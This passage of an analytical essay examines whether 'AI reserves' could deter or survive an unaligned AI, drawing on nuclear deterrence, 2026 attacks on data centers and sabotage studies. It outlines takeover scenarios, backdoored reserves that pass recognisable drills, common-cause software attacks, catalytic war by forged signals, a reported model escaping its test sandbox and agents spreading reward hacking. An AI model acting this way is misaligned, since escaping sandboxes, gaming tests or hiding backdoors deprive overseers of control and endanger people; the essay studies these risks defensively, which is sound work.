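Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, modelled how this leverage could disappear. He considered an AI that doesn't care about people and no longer needs their work. There is then a deal that the AI prefers to conflict, and that leaves people better off than before AI, only if

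*x* < γ,

where *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before, and γ is the damage people could do to the AI as a fraction of its maximum output. In Mohseni's main example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them. But they must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If its potential output grows tenfold and people can still do only the same amount of damage, γ falls to a tenth of its previous value.

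A reserve with a fixed capacity to do damage would therefore become less useful as the AI grew. Nuclear-armed submarines have had less of this problem, because their weapons can still easily destroy modern cities. Mohseni assumed without proof that an AI's losses from conflict would shrink relative to its output. A reserve that ran improving AI might also partly keep up. But the keepers of a static reserve could face pressure to use it while it was still useful.

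Rendall and colleagues described similar pressures between states, arguing that a race could end with the United States losing to China, with a war between them, or with people losing control of AI altogether. States have often fought preventive wars when they feared being overtaken, but Rendall and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

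Those doubts would matter less if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues thought a rival might then risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis. They added that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack, and that a state might enter a confrontation because it didn't know a hidden cyberattack had disabled its systems.

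### Would anyone use the surviving force?

A force that survives an attack deters only if the enemy thinks somebody might use it. In the 1970s Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described a Soviet attack designed to discourage the American president from retaliating. The Soviet Union would destroy American missile silos and bomber bases with part of its force, but spare the cities and keep enough missiles to destroy the cities later. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were not accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet silos. He could fire them at Soviet cities and lose American ones in return, or he could give in.

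The economist Jerome Rothenberg (1967) had already considered the logic behind this scenario in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*. He thought that once deterrence had failed, it would not be especially rational for the victim to carry out its threat against enemy cities, particularly if the enemy had kept weapons back to punish retaliation. But he argued that a sensible attacker could not rely on a rational response, because people make worse decisions under extreme stress and a government under attack might retaliate against its own interests.

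Schelling had made a related argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Even a government's leaders cannot be sure how it will respond in a crisis, because the response may depend on who is in the room, what information has arrived and who holds delegated authority.

Nitze's critics also questioned whether the United States would see the attack as limited. Striking the silos would take a great many warheads, and the fallout could kill millions. The Soviet Union would be staking its survival on an enormous operation it had never been able to rehearse, and on American restraint afterwards. Nitze's scenario was possible, but it required an attacker that was very confident and willing to gamble.

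The AI version of this scenario may be harder to dismiss. An unaligned AI could attack most of the aligned AI, spare the population, and threaten to release an engineered plague if anything retaliated. An aligned reserve would presumably want to keep people alive, so it might not retaliate. Its response might also be easier to predict than that of frightened human leaders, especially if the attacker had stolen a copy of its weights and could test how it responded to threats.

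Tan's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reserve has a 50% chance of surviving, but only a 10% chance that anyone would use it if it did. The attacker then has a 95% chance of avoiding retaliation. If it wins its prize whenever it avoids retaliation, the prize it needs falls from 102 to about 6.

However, the threat works only if people expect surrender to keep them safe. If they expected an unaligned AI to kill them anyway, they would lose little by retaliating. The AI would have to persuade them that it would keep its promise to spare them, even though it was about to become more powerful and nobody could enforce the bargain. A threat to resist is also more credible than a threat to punish, because stopping the attacker from securing its gains might save the survivors, while destroying things in revenge would not help them.

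### Launching on a warning

A vulnerable force gives its owner, as well as its enemy, a reason to strike first. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80% of American strategic bombers, with at least 95% confidence, if the United States did nothing to protect them. The United States could then hurt the Soviet Union badly only by striking first. They warned that this "should make us rather trigger happy" and would affect the Soviets equally, because each side's only defence would be to attack before the other did.

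A country can try to avoid losing its weapons by launching on warning, which means firing them after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's weapons arrive. Schelling thought that a force able to react within fifteen minutes might be a powerful deterrent, but it would leave its owner with an awful choice. Firing might start a war over a false alarm set off by a flock of seagulls or a meteor, while waiting might leave the owner with nothing to fire if the attack was real.

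Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. If the daily chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm means only about a 1% chance that an attack is under way. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm means a 50% chance that one is under way.

In the first version of the game above, a side should strike once it thinks an attack is more than 9% likely. An alarm would be enough to make it launch if it had already put the day's chance of attack at about one in 1,000. With reserves, it would wait until it thought an attack was 67% likely, so an alarm would be enough only if its earlier estimate was at least about one in 50. The sensors are equally unreliable in both cases, but a side with reserves can more safely wait for better evidence.

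Schelling found that warning systems could also produce the gradual spiral of fear missing from his first model. A side that becomes more worried will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. The other side notices the greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because keeping it would depend largely on a decision made in a future emergency.

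A survivable force can reduce the danger of war even if it causes more accidents. Schelling gave the example of keeping bombers in the air, where an accident may be more likely than on the ground. Those bombers are safe from attack, so their country can take longer to respond to an ambiguous warning, and the enemy has less reason to fear a hasty response. A constantly running AI reserve might similarly have more accidents than chips in a locked store, but its keepers would be under less pressure to act at the first sign of trouble.

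For an AI reserve, the warning of an attack might be strange network traffic or several data centers failing at once. Its keepers might have only seconds before hostile code reached the reserve. They could disconnect it from outside networks fairly safely and reconnect it later, but they could not call back a destructive cyberweapon. If the reserve could survive only by attacking immediately, its keepers would be under pressure to make the more dangerous choice, and they might let software decide because people were too slow.

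An unaligned AI could exploit that haste. Schelling mentioned work by Arthur Lee Burns on "catalytic war", in which a third party provokes two others into fighting. An AI that could forge sensor readings or messages might make two countries attack each other's reserves without revealing that it existed. It could also set off repeated false alarms until the keepers of a reserve started ignoring alarms.

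Standing down might be hard even after everyone recognised an alarm as false. Schelling warned that two sides on high alert could each deter an attack, but that whichever relaxed first would be exposed. People who had disconnected their data centers would lose money and public services every day, while an AI that had hidden copies of itself might be able to wait much longer.

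## What attacks could disable a reserve?

Tan's formula takes a reserve's chance of survival as given, but that chance depends on the attacker's methods, of which bombing the building is only the most obvious.

### Drones and missiles

Russia fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022, but such attacks became common only in 2026. In *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October.

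In early March, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, since it affected everything from banking to consumer services. Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July, this time with missiles, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

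On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE "availability zones", as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Availability zones are groups of data centers within a region, kept far enough apart that a local fault should not spread. In Bahrain, the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what AWS's backup design could withstand. Most customers had already recovered in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

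Something similar happened in the war in Ukraine. On 25 September Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in Kyiv, but the company said backup sites kept all its services running. The next day a strike forced another Kyiv operator, Cosmonova, to shut down its data center, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026).

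Ukraine retaliated with drone strikes on three data centers belonging to Yandex, a company often compared to Google: Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and the Vladimir region on 11 October. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported that the Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped operating and that Kaluga lost several modules. Russians could not order taxis, make payments or check their email. Repairs will reportedly take months (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*).

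An enemy that knows about a reserve may attack it before it is finished. On 14 October drones attacked a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reported that a Sberbank executive confirmed the attack. Photographs suggested damage to the building, and the raid killed one person in the nearby city, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

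### How far did dispersal help?

Distant copies saved most of Amazon's customers. Nearby copies were less reliable, because the zones in Bahrain were far enough apart to limit a fire or power cut to one zone, but too close together to limit the damage from a war in the same way.

Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. If the sites were equal, each of those five would have carried a fifth more work than usual. Ukraine struck three of the six in four days, more than Yandex's drills had covered. The company's cloud service switched to emergency mode, which an industry analyst took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

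Storing data abroad can also protect it for political reasons. CSIS credited Ukraine with moving data to cloud sites inside and outside the country. Russian missiles could reach many of the foreign sites, but bombing a data center in a NATO country would risk a much larger war. That risk might not deter an unaligned AI.

The machines were harder to replace than the data. Ukraine hit the data centers that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily buy again, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

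The record on deterrence is also discouraging. Russia hit Kyiv's data centers in September even though Ukraine could clearly retaliate, and Ukraine did so within two weeks.

Drone attacks by states are a poor guide to what a superhuman attacker would do. An Iranian outlet published a list of 29 targets across four countries, and the strikes on Yandex came a day or two apart, which gave engineers some time to react. Both campaigns seemed designed to cause economic pain, and there is no sign that either country was trying to destroy every copy of anything. An attacker that wanted to disarm people would keep its targets secret and try to hit everything at once, including the backups and the repair crews. The 2026 attacks therefore suggest a minimum for how vulnerable ordinary data centers are, but they are much weaker evidence about small hidden sites, which nobody is known to have attacked.

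### Sabotage and lost power

Data centers are hard to protect because they are large and cannot move. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, compared them to giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment. CNN reported that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones.

Attackers may be able to disable a data center without bombs. In November 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, toured a large AI data center with former special forces soldiers. One of the soldiers thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year (Harris and Harris, 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*). The facility was worth about $2 billion, so each dollar spent on the attack would idle roughly $100,000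 worth of data center.

The published version blacks out the method, and the estimate depends mostly on the judgement of two people. One of the soldiers said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The repair time is more worrying than the attack's low price, because many critical components have waiting lists of several years and Chinese factories make a lot of them. The owners of a reserve could store spares, but only for the failures they had anticipated.

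Harris and Harris considered perfect security impossible. They wanted defences good enough that victims could tell who had attacked them, so that a threat to retaliate would be credible. That aim is sensible against China, but it would be harder to achieve against an AI that could act through hired criminals or leave false evidence pointing to a rival government.

An attacker can disable a data center without touching it by cutting its power. The largest new AI campuses have their own power supplies and transmission lines, which the Modern War Institute at West Point considers a new class of strategic target. Some large data centers also use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Hackers can interfere with power and water supplies remotely. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly going beyond stealing data and trying to disrupt physical infrastructure through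 industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and switch circuits. Similar computers run the cooling in a data center.

A small reserve is safer from power cuts, since eight chips can run for months on stored diesel. But a modern generator has a computerised controller, which people have to build, program and repair.

### Breaking in

Intruders can erase huge amounts of data. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers and the country's security service reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes at the Russian data center OwenCloud.ru. War on the Rocks described the operation as disrupting the aerospace, oil and telecommunications industries and the military. That much storage could hold about 190 copies of Kimi K3, and the intruders could have erased them all if they had been in that one system. Many copies protected by the same password are therefore not much safer than a single copy.

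AI is making intrusion easier. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding new flaws. Anthropic announced a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, so those findings probably understate what AI can do now.

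Exploiting a flaw means turning a known mistake into a working attack. Faster exploitation is a particular problem for a reserve that its keepers rarely update. When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix often shows attackers where the mistake was. Installing the fix keeps users safe, but a reserve sealed six months ago would still contain every mistake corrected elsewhere since then, and the attacker would have a list of them. The attacker would still have to reach the machines, which is the best argument for keeping them off the internet.

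### Tampering before delivery

An attacker doesn't need to break in if the equipment is already compromised when it arrives. Harris and Harris were especially concerned about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and memory. These chips keep working when the server is off, and they can read the low-level software that connects the hardware to the operating system. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them. Harris and Harris expected Chinese intelligence to be targeting the company already. Their guess is plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has succeeded.

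Inspecting equipment on arrival helps, but they did not think it was enough against an opponent that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No country could do that quickly for AI servers. Buying ordinary equipment at random from many shops would make it harder to tamper with a particular reserve, but would not help if every unit the factory made had the flaw.

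Software has the same weakness. A former operative who had carried out cyberattacks for a government told Harris and Harris about several incidents in which someone had compromised code libraries used by leading AI companies.

OpenAI said the report's claims about poor security at AI labs appeared outdated, according to Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. However, Greg Allen, an AI specialist at CSIS, agreed with the report that Chinese attackers had a clear advantage over American AI firms. Both comments date from 2025, and outsiders have little way to check how much security has improved since then.

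An unaligned AI could not have tampered with anything made before it existed. Old servers in a locked warehouse might still contain Chinese or American backdoors, which the AI could discover and use.

### Why more copies may not help

The most serious threat to a dispersed reserve is probably common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event disables many supposedly independent copies at once.

Suppose people build ten reserves in ten countries, all with the same model, chips and software. A missile that destroys one leaves nine. A software attack could go differently:

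1. The attacker obtains the same kind of server and software, and perhaps a stolen copy of the weights. It studies them on its own premises, where failed attempts set off no alarms.
2. It finds a flaw that lets it disable or take over the machine.
3. The other nine reserves are identical, so they contain the same flaw.
4. The attacker gets its code to all ten, for example inside an update or a replacement part, and sets it off everywhere at the same moment.

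An attacker needs ten missiles to destroy ten buildings, but only one discovery to disable ten identical computers, or a thousand. The defender can still hinder the fourth step by making the reserves hard to reach, but building more of them does not hinder the first three.

The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much this matters. Each reserve has a 10% chance of failing in an attack. In the middle column, the failures are independent. In the last column, one percentage point of each reserve's risk comes from a flaw that all the reserves share.

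| Number of reserves | Chance that all fail, no shared flaw | Chance that all fail, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1.0% |

If a shared flaw is the main danger, a third reserve is hardly worth building, and a fourth is worth even less. An owner who assumed that reserves fail independently would overestimate the safety of ten reserves by a factor of about 100 million.

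A milder version of this happened in November 2026, when someone inserted malicious code into software that Optimizely's customers use to run their websites. The affected sites were in dozens of countries and in different industries, but all had installed this software. *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a security executive who pointed out that one compromised supplier can make a map of cyberattacks look much worse than the number of separate incidents would suggest.

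Identical copies of an AI share the same weaknesses. A message that tricks one copy into misbehaving will probably trick the others, and if training gave the model a hidden bad habit, every copy has it. Staff can also cause the copies to fail together, if the same technicians service every site or follow the same mistaken manual.

Connecting the reserves to each other adds another danger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) found that among AI agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Cheating on a task is very different from joining an attack, but the result suggests that one corrupted AI could influence others without hacking them.

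### Why a subverted reserve is worse than a destroyed one

A subverted reserve still appears to work but no longer serves its owners. An attacker might alter the AI's weights so that it fails when it receives a real order to retaliate, or add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The attacker might instead corrupt the news and orders that reach the AI.

People who lose a reserve to a bomb know it, so they can build another, warn their allies or become more cautious. People whose reserve has been subverted may not know, and so go on taking risks that only a working one would justify. In the earlier game with made-up payoffs, a reserve let people hold back until they thought an attack was 37.5% likely, rather than 9%.

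Suppose the defenders think an attack is 30% likely. With a working reserve, waiting is worth −0.5 and striking is worth −1.1, so they wait. If the attacker has secretly disabled the reserve, waiting is actually worth −8, but the defenders would still reasonably choose to wait because they believe the reserve works.

The reserve would also no longer deter anyone, because an attacker that controls it has no reason to fear it. The attacker could use it to learn where other reserves are or what would make people surrender. After the main attack, survivors would probably ask the reserve which computers were safe, and the attacker could use it to send them to unsafe ones, which would not be possible if the reserve had been destroyed.

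Testing may not reveal the problem. If the AI behaves badly only when it receives a genuine order, it will pass any drill it can recognise. Keepers could make drills more realistic, but a drill realistic enough to fool the AI might also fool the staff or the enemy.

Three separate reserves could check each other's advice, and two honest ones would outvote one that the attacker controlled. But if all three were identical and the attacker had subverted them all, they would agree, and the vote would only make people more confident in the compromised advice.

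Fear of subversion can do damage by itself. An attacker that failed to get into a reserve might plant evidence that it had succeeded. The owners might then shut down an uncompromised reserve, or hesitate to use it when they needed it.

### Isolation, variety and checked copies

The simplest protection is to keep a reserve away from outside networks. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed security levels for AI companies, the strictest of which includes a completely isolated network, regular inspections of devices, and hardware with most of its communication disabled. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that reaching that level would be "really hard". An AI security expert thought that even the level below would take one and a half to two years, and that the strictest would almost certainly require new buildings. These levels are mainly meant to prevent theft, and a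 reserve also needs protection from sabotage.

Isolation has failed before. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010, reached a plant with no direct internet connection. An AI might also find its own way out. Perrigo described a test in which an OpenAI model had to retrieve some text from a program that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a weakness in the machine it was running on and used it to leave its test environment, which nobody had asked it to do. If an attacker subverted the AI inside an isolated reserve, the isolation would have to keep that AI in as well as keep other attackers out.

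Isolated systems still need updates, and someone has to carry them in. Delivering a new version is easy, but checking whether it is safe could take weeks. The attacker's AI might be improving during that time.

Using different designs is the direct way to guard against common-cause failure. Suppose people divide the ten reserves in the table into two groups of five, each with its own design. If the two designs have nothing in common, the chance of losing all ten falls from 1% to about 0.01%. But if there is a 0.2% chance of a flaw that affects both designs, the chance of losing every reserve cannot fall below 0.2%, however many reserves they build.

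Designs that look different often share a supplier. The same weights can run on chips from AMD or Nvidia, which adds useful variety. But Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the processors for all frontier AI chips, so one compromised factory could affect both brands. Changing the chips also doesn't change the model. Developers could train a second model separately, at great expense, but both would probably learn from much of the same internet text and could pick up some of the same weaknesses.

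A very capable attacker could also overcome modest variety by searching harder. If it has an 80% chance of breaking any one design, it has a 64% chance of breaking both of two designs, a 33% chance of breaking all of five and an 11% chance of breaking all of ten. There are not ten independent makers of advanced AI chips. Variety might still delay the attack, since the attacker has to prepare a separate attack for each design and keep them all secret until the last one is ready. It also reduces speed, because engineers tune AI software closely to one kind of chip and would have to repeat the work for each of the others.

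Offline copies are the cheapest remedy. The keepers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and write it on paper. Checking a copy of K3 against that fingerprint would mean reading all 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 52 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. They should run the check on several machines from different makers, because a compromised computer could display the right fingerprint for the wrong file.

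The fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made. If the attacker corrupted the model during training, the keepers would be protecting a corrupted model. They also need to keep old versions. If they overwrite backups after 30 days, an attacker that stays unnoticed for 31 days can corrupt every copy they have.

Giving reserves their updates at different times can limit the trade-off between safety and up-to-date models. One group could receive new versions every month, another only after a year, and a third could stay sealed. A poisoned update would reach the first group immediately, but people would have a year to notice it before it reached the second. The groups with older models would be weaker and contain more known flaws, so they would need stricter isolation.

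Isolation works best for a reserve meant for rebuilding. The keepers of a reserve that has to fight a fast-improving AI have to let in recent models and security fixes, as well as news from outside.

Smaller systems are easier to protect. Harris and Harris suggested starting with prototypes as small as a single chip or a group of eight, which engineers could build quickly, test by attacking them, and repair before trying anything larger. AMD ran one copy of Kimi K3 on eight chips. A government could plausibly inspect every part of a machine that small and guard it day and night. It could not do the same for the hundreds of thousands of chips in a large data center, which would hold most of the power to fight back.

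## Could a far more capable attacker find hidden forces?

An attacker can't bomb a reserve without knowing where it is, and a hacker needs a way to reach its machines. Since the 1950s, governments have hidden their nuclear weapons and searched for each other's. That contest is the best-studied guide to whether people could hide anything from a much more capable AI.

### What a disarming strike takes

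Unlike submarines, mobile launchers (the missile trucks that Russia and China use) have to hide on land. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, their crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud.

To disarm such an enemy, an attacker has to find every submarine and launcher and track them until its weapons arrive. It has to hit them all at nearly the same time, along with the silos, bomber bases and command posts, and then intercept whatever the enemy still launches.

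Tracking is necessary because sightings go out of date. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. If a missile lands 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile lands after ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 300 square kilometres. The attacker may have to cover the whole area with nuclear explosions, and it has a limited number of warheads.

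### The case that hiding is getting harder

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better accuracy and sensors have made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about a 90% chance by 2017.

If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would need 25 warheads to have a 90% chance of destroying it, assuming the warheads succeed or fail independently. If each has a 90% chance, two warheads give a 99% chance.

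During the Cold War, attackers could not simply send more warheads at a target, because the first explosion might destroy or deflect the warheads behind it. Lieber and Press think accuracy solves this problem, as Ludvik (2017) explained in *Article Review 88*. In their view, a modern warhead that reaches its target will destroy it, so a second warhead matters only if the first broke down on the way, and then there is no explosion to interfere with the second.

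Destroying every silo is still hard. An attacker that fired two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave two intact on average and have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Three warheads per silo would raise that chance to 82%, and four would raise it to 98%. Common-cause failure threatens attackers too, since a shared fault in the missiles' guidance could ruin the whole attack.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to avoid most of the fallout. That would kill far fewer civilians, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

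None of this helps against a target that the attacker can't find, so the argument about submarines and mobile launchers depends on sensors. The best evidence comes from the Cold War. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines. The early ones carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The Navy listened for them with underwater microphones in a layer of the deep ocean where sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones could not pinpoint a submarine, but they showed aircraft and quiet American submarines where to search. An American submarine could then trail a Soviet one, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing.

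The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay near home. Its navy could protect them there, and sound didn't carry as far in the shallow water. The Americans developed new listening equipment and reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines by hull number. Long and Green took no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

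They also found that well-informed outsiders had underestimated the searchers. Wohlstetter worried that the United States had incomplete information about where Soviet airfields were, while American intelligence officers were choosing targets using interviews with people who had returned from the Soviet Union, eventually more than 300,000 of them. From 1960, satellites also photographed the whole country. This suggests that the owners of a hidden force may be among the last to learn that somebody has found it.

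### Replies to Lieber and Press

Critics accepted the point about silos but doubted it mattered much. In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, Saperstein objected that Lieber and Press had not shown a significant threat to submarines. Carr and MacDonald, writing alongside him, pointed out that only the United States and Russia keep a large share of their weapons in silos. They also complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding.

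Lieber and Press answered that submarines had been vulnerable before and could be again. The United States was building submarines that would have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China invented over the next 30 to 40 years. But as Ludvik noted, outsiders know how vulnerable Soviet submarines were because that information is no longer secret, while secrecy still hides the vulnerability of today's submarines. Lieber and Press had also studied how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but conceded that the results did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

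Physics makes submarines harder to find than launchers. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines claims that radar satellites could spot a submarine from the waves it makes at the surface. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it were already pointed at the right area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

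Radar is a greater threat to launchers, since it works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 military radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. Even those could have imaged a given area in fine detail only 20% to 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each one surveys far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran thought hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. At those prices, building a thousand would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which a great power could easily afford.

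Seeing a launcher is only useful if the searcher recognises it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary lorry. Suppose there were 100 of these among 300,000 ordinary lorries, and a computer program could classify both kinds correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 missile lorries and 3,000 ordinary ones. The attacker would have to destroy about 3,100 vehicles and might still suffer retaliation from the one missile the program missed.

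MacDonald concluded in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate could keep launchers safe today, and that technical countermeasures could do so in the near future. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, likewise found that cheap countermeasures could defeat tracking by space radar.

Experience from war is less clear. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green considered this a poor guide to nuclear war, because American intelligence had not studied the Scud crews' habits beforehand. The crews also avoided radio and took their orders by landline or courier. This made them hard to find, but it would also slow retaliation, including by an AI reserve that kept silent.

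The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. They expected rich countries to manage this and poorer ones to struggle. Their strongest evidence also involves a searcher with better technology than the side that was hiding, as people would face with a superhuman AI.

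### Would advanced AI make the difference?

A far more capable attacker might find hidden forces because intelligence agencies already collect more data than human analysts can examine. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites, magnetic sensors and intercepted messages to narrow the search. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones or break into the systems that a navy uses to communicate with its own submarines.

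Winter-Levy thought this would be harder than it sounds. Most underwater drones have little endurance, and covering even part of the ocean would take enormous numbers of them. Some would have to operate in waters where the country hiding the submarines could sabotage them. That country could also jam signals, protect its submarines with its own sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. To protect mobile launchers, it could put netting over roads and use decoys and faster trucks. It could do all of this even if its AI were worse than its rival's.

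His other argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A navy can practise following one submarine, but not sinking all of them at once. Hackers can't safely rehearse an attack on the networks that carry nuclear orders, because the enemy might mistake a test for the start of a war. They can practise on a model of the network, but its accuracy will be limited by how much they know about the real one, whose design is closely guarded.

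Small surprises can ruin a plan that has never been tested against its real target. Fetter and Sankaran described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which worked well until its testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles. It was then right about 25% of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. In the Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. The system needed eleven software changes to work properly, and an attacker in a nuclear war would have no time to make any.

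No one has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) attributes the wide range of predictions about such an attack partly to uncertainty about how reliable and accurate the missiles would be when launched together.

Some attackers might strike without expecting to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy described a school of thought in which losing two cities is enormously different from losing twenty. But he and Lalwani doubted that a president would risk the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when no other country had nuclear weapons.

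Others expect a large lead in AI to overcome these obstacles eventually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives low odds to finding and destroying every weapon, but treats a combination of methods as plausible. An attack on the enemy's leaders and communications might delay retaliation by minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons. Missile defences would then have to stop only a few surviving missiles. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time to improve its AI and its defences. China could probably use that time because it has an AI industry. Russia has almost none, so it would eventually fall too far behind.

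In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thought the attacker's best opportunity would be a surprise attack in peacetime. Most of the enemy's mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most of its submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the enemy's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while enemy leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation.

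Pimpale's plan depends on missile defence. He assumed that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it, but 44 interceptors would cover only eleven warheads, far fewer than a single submarine can carry. He thought AI could reduce costs so far that a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimated that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare such an attack.

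That estimate is a judgement about technology nobody has built, but his dates for AI itself look too late. He expected AI to handle multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s, yet the strongest models of 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Winter-Levy agreed that very fast progress could open dangerous gaps. The danger depends on whether the searcher's AI improves faster than the hider can adapt. A hider could see a rival filling the ocean with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and respond, but it might not notice that the rival had found a better way to analyse data it already had.

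### AI that helps the hider

AI can also help people deceive a searcher. Lalwani cited the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Geist also suspects that some of the searcher's problems may require too much computation even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy was not sure about making so strong a claim.

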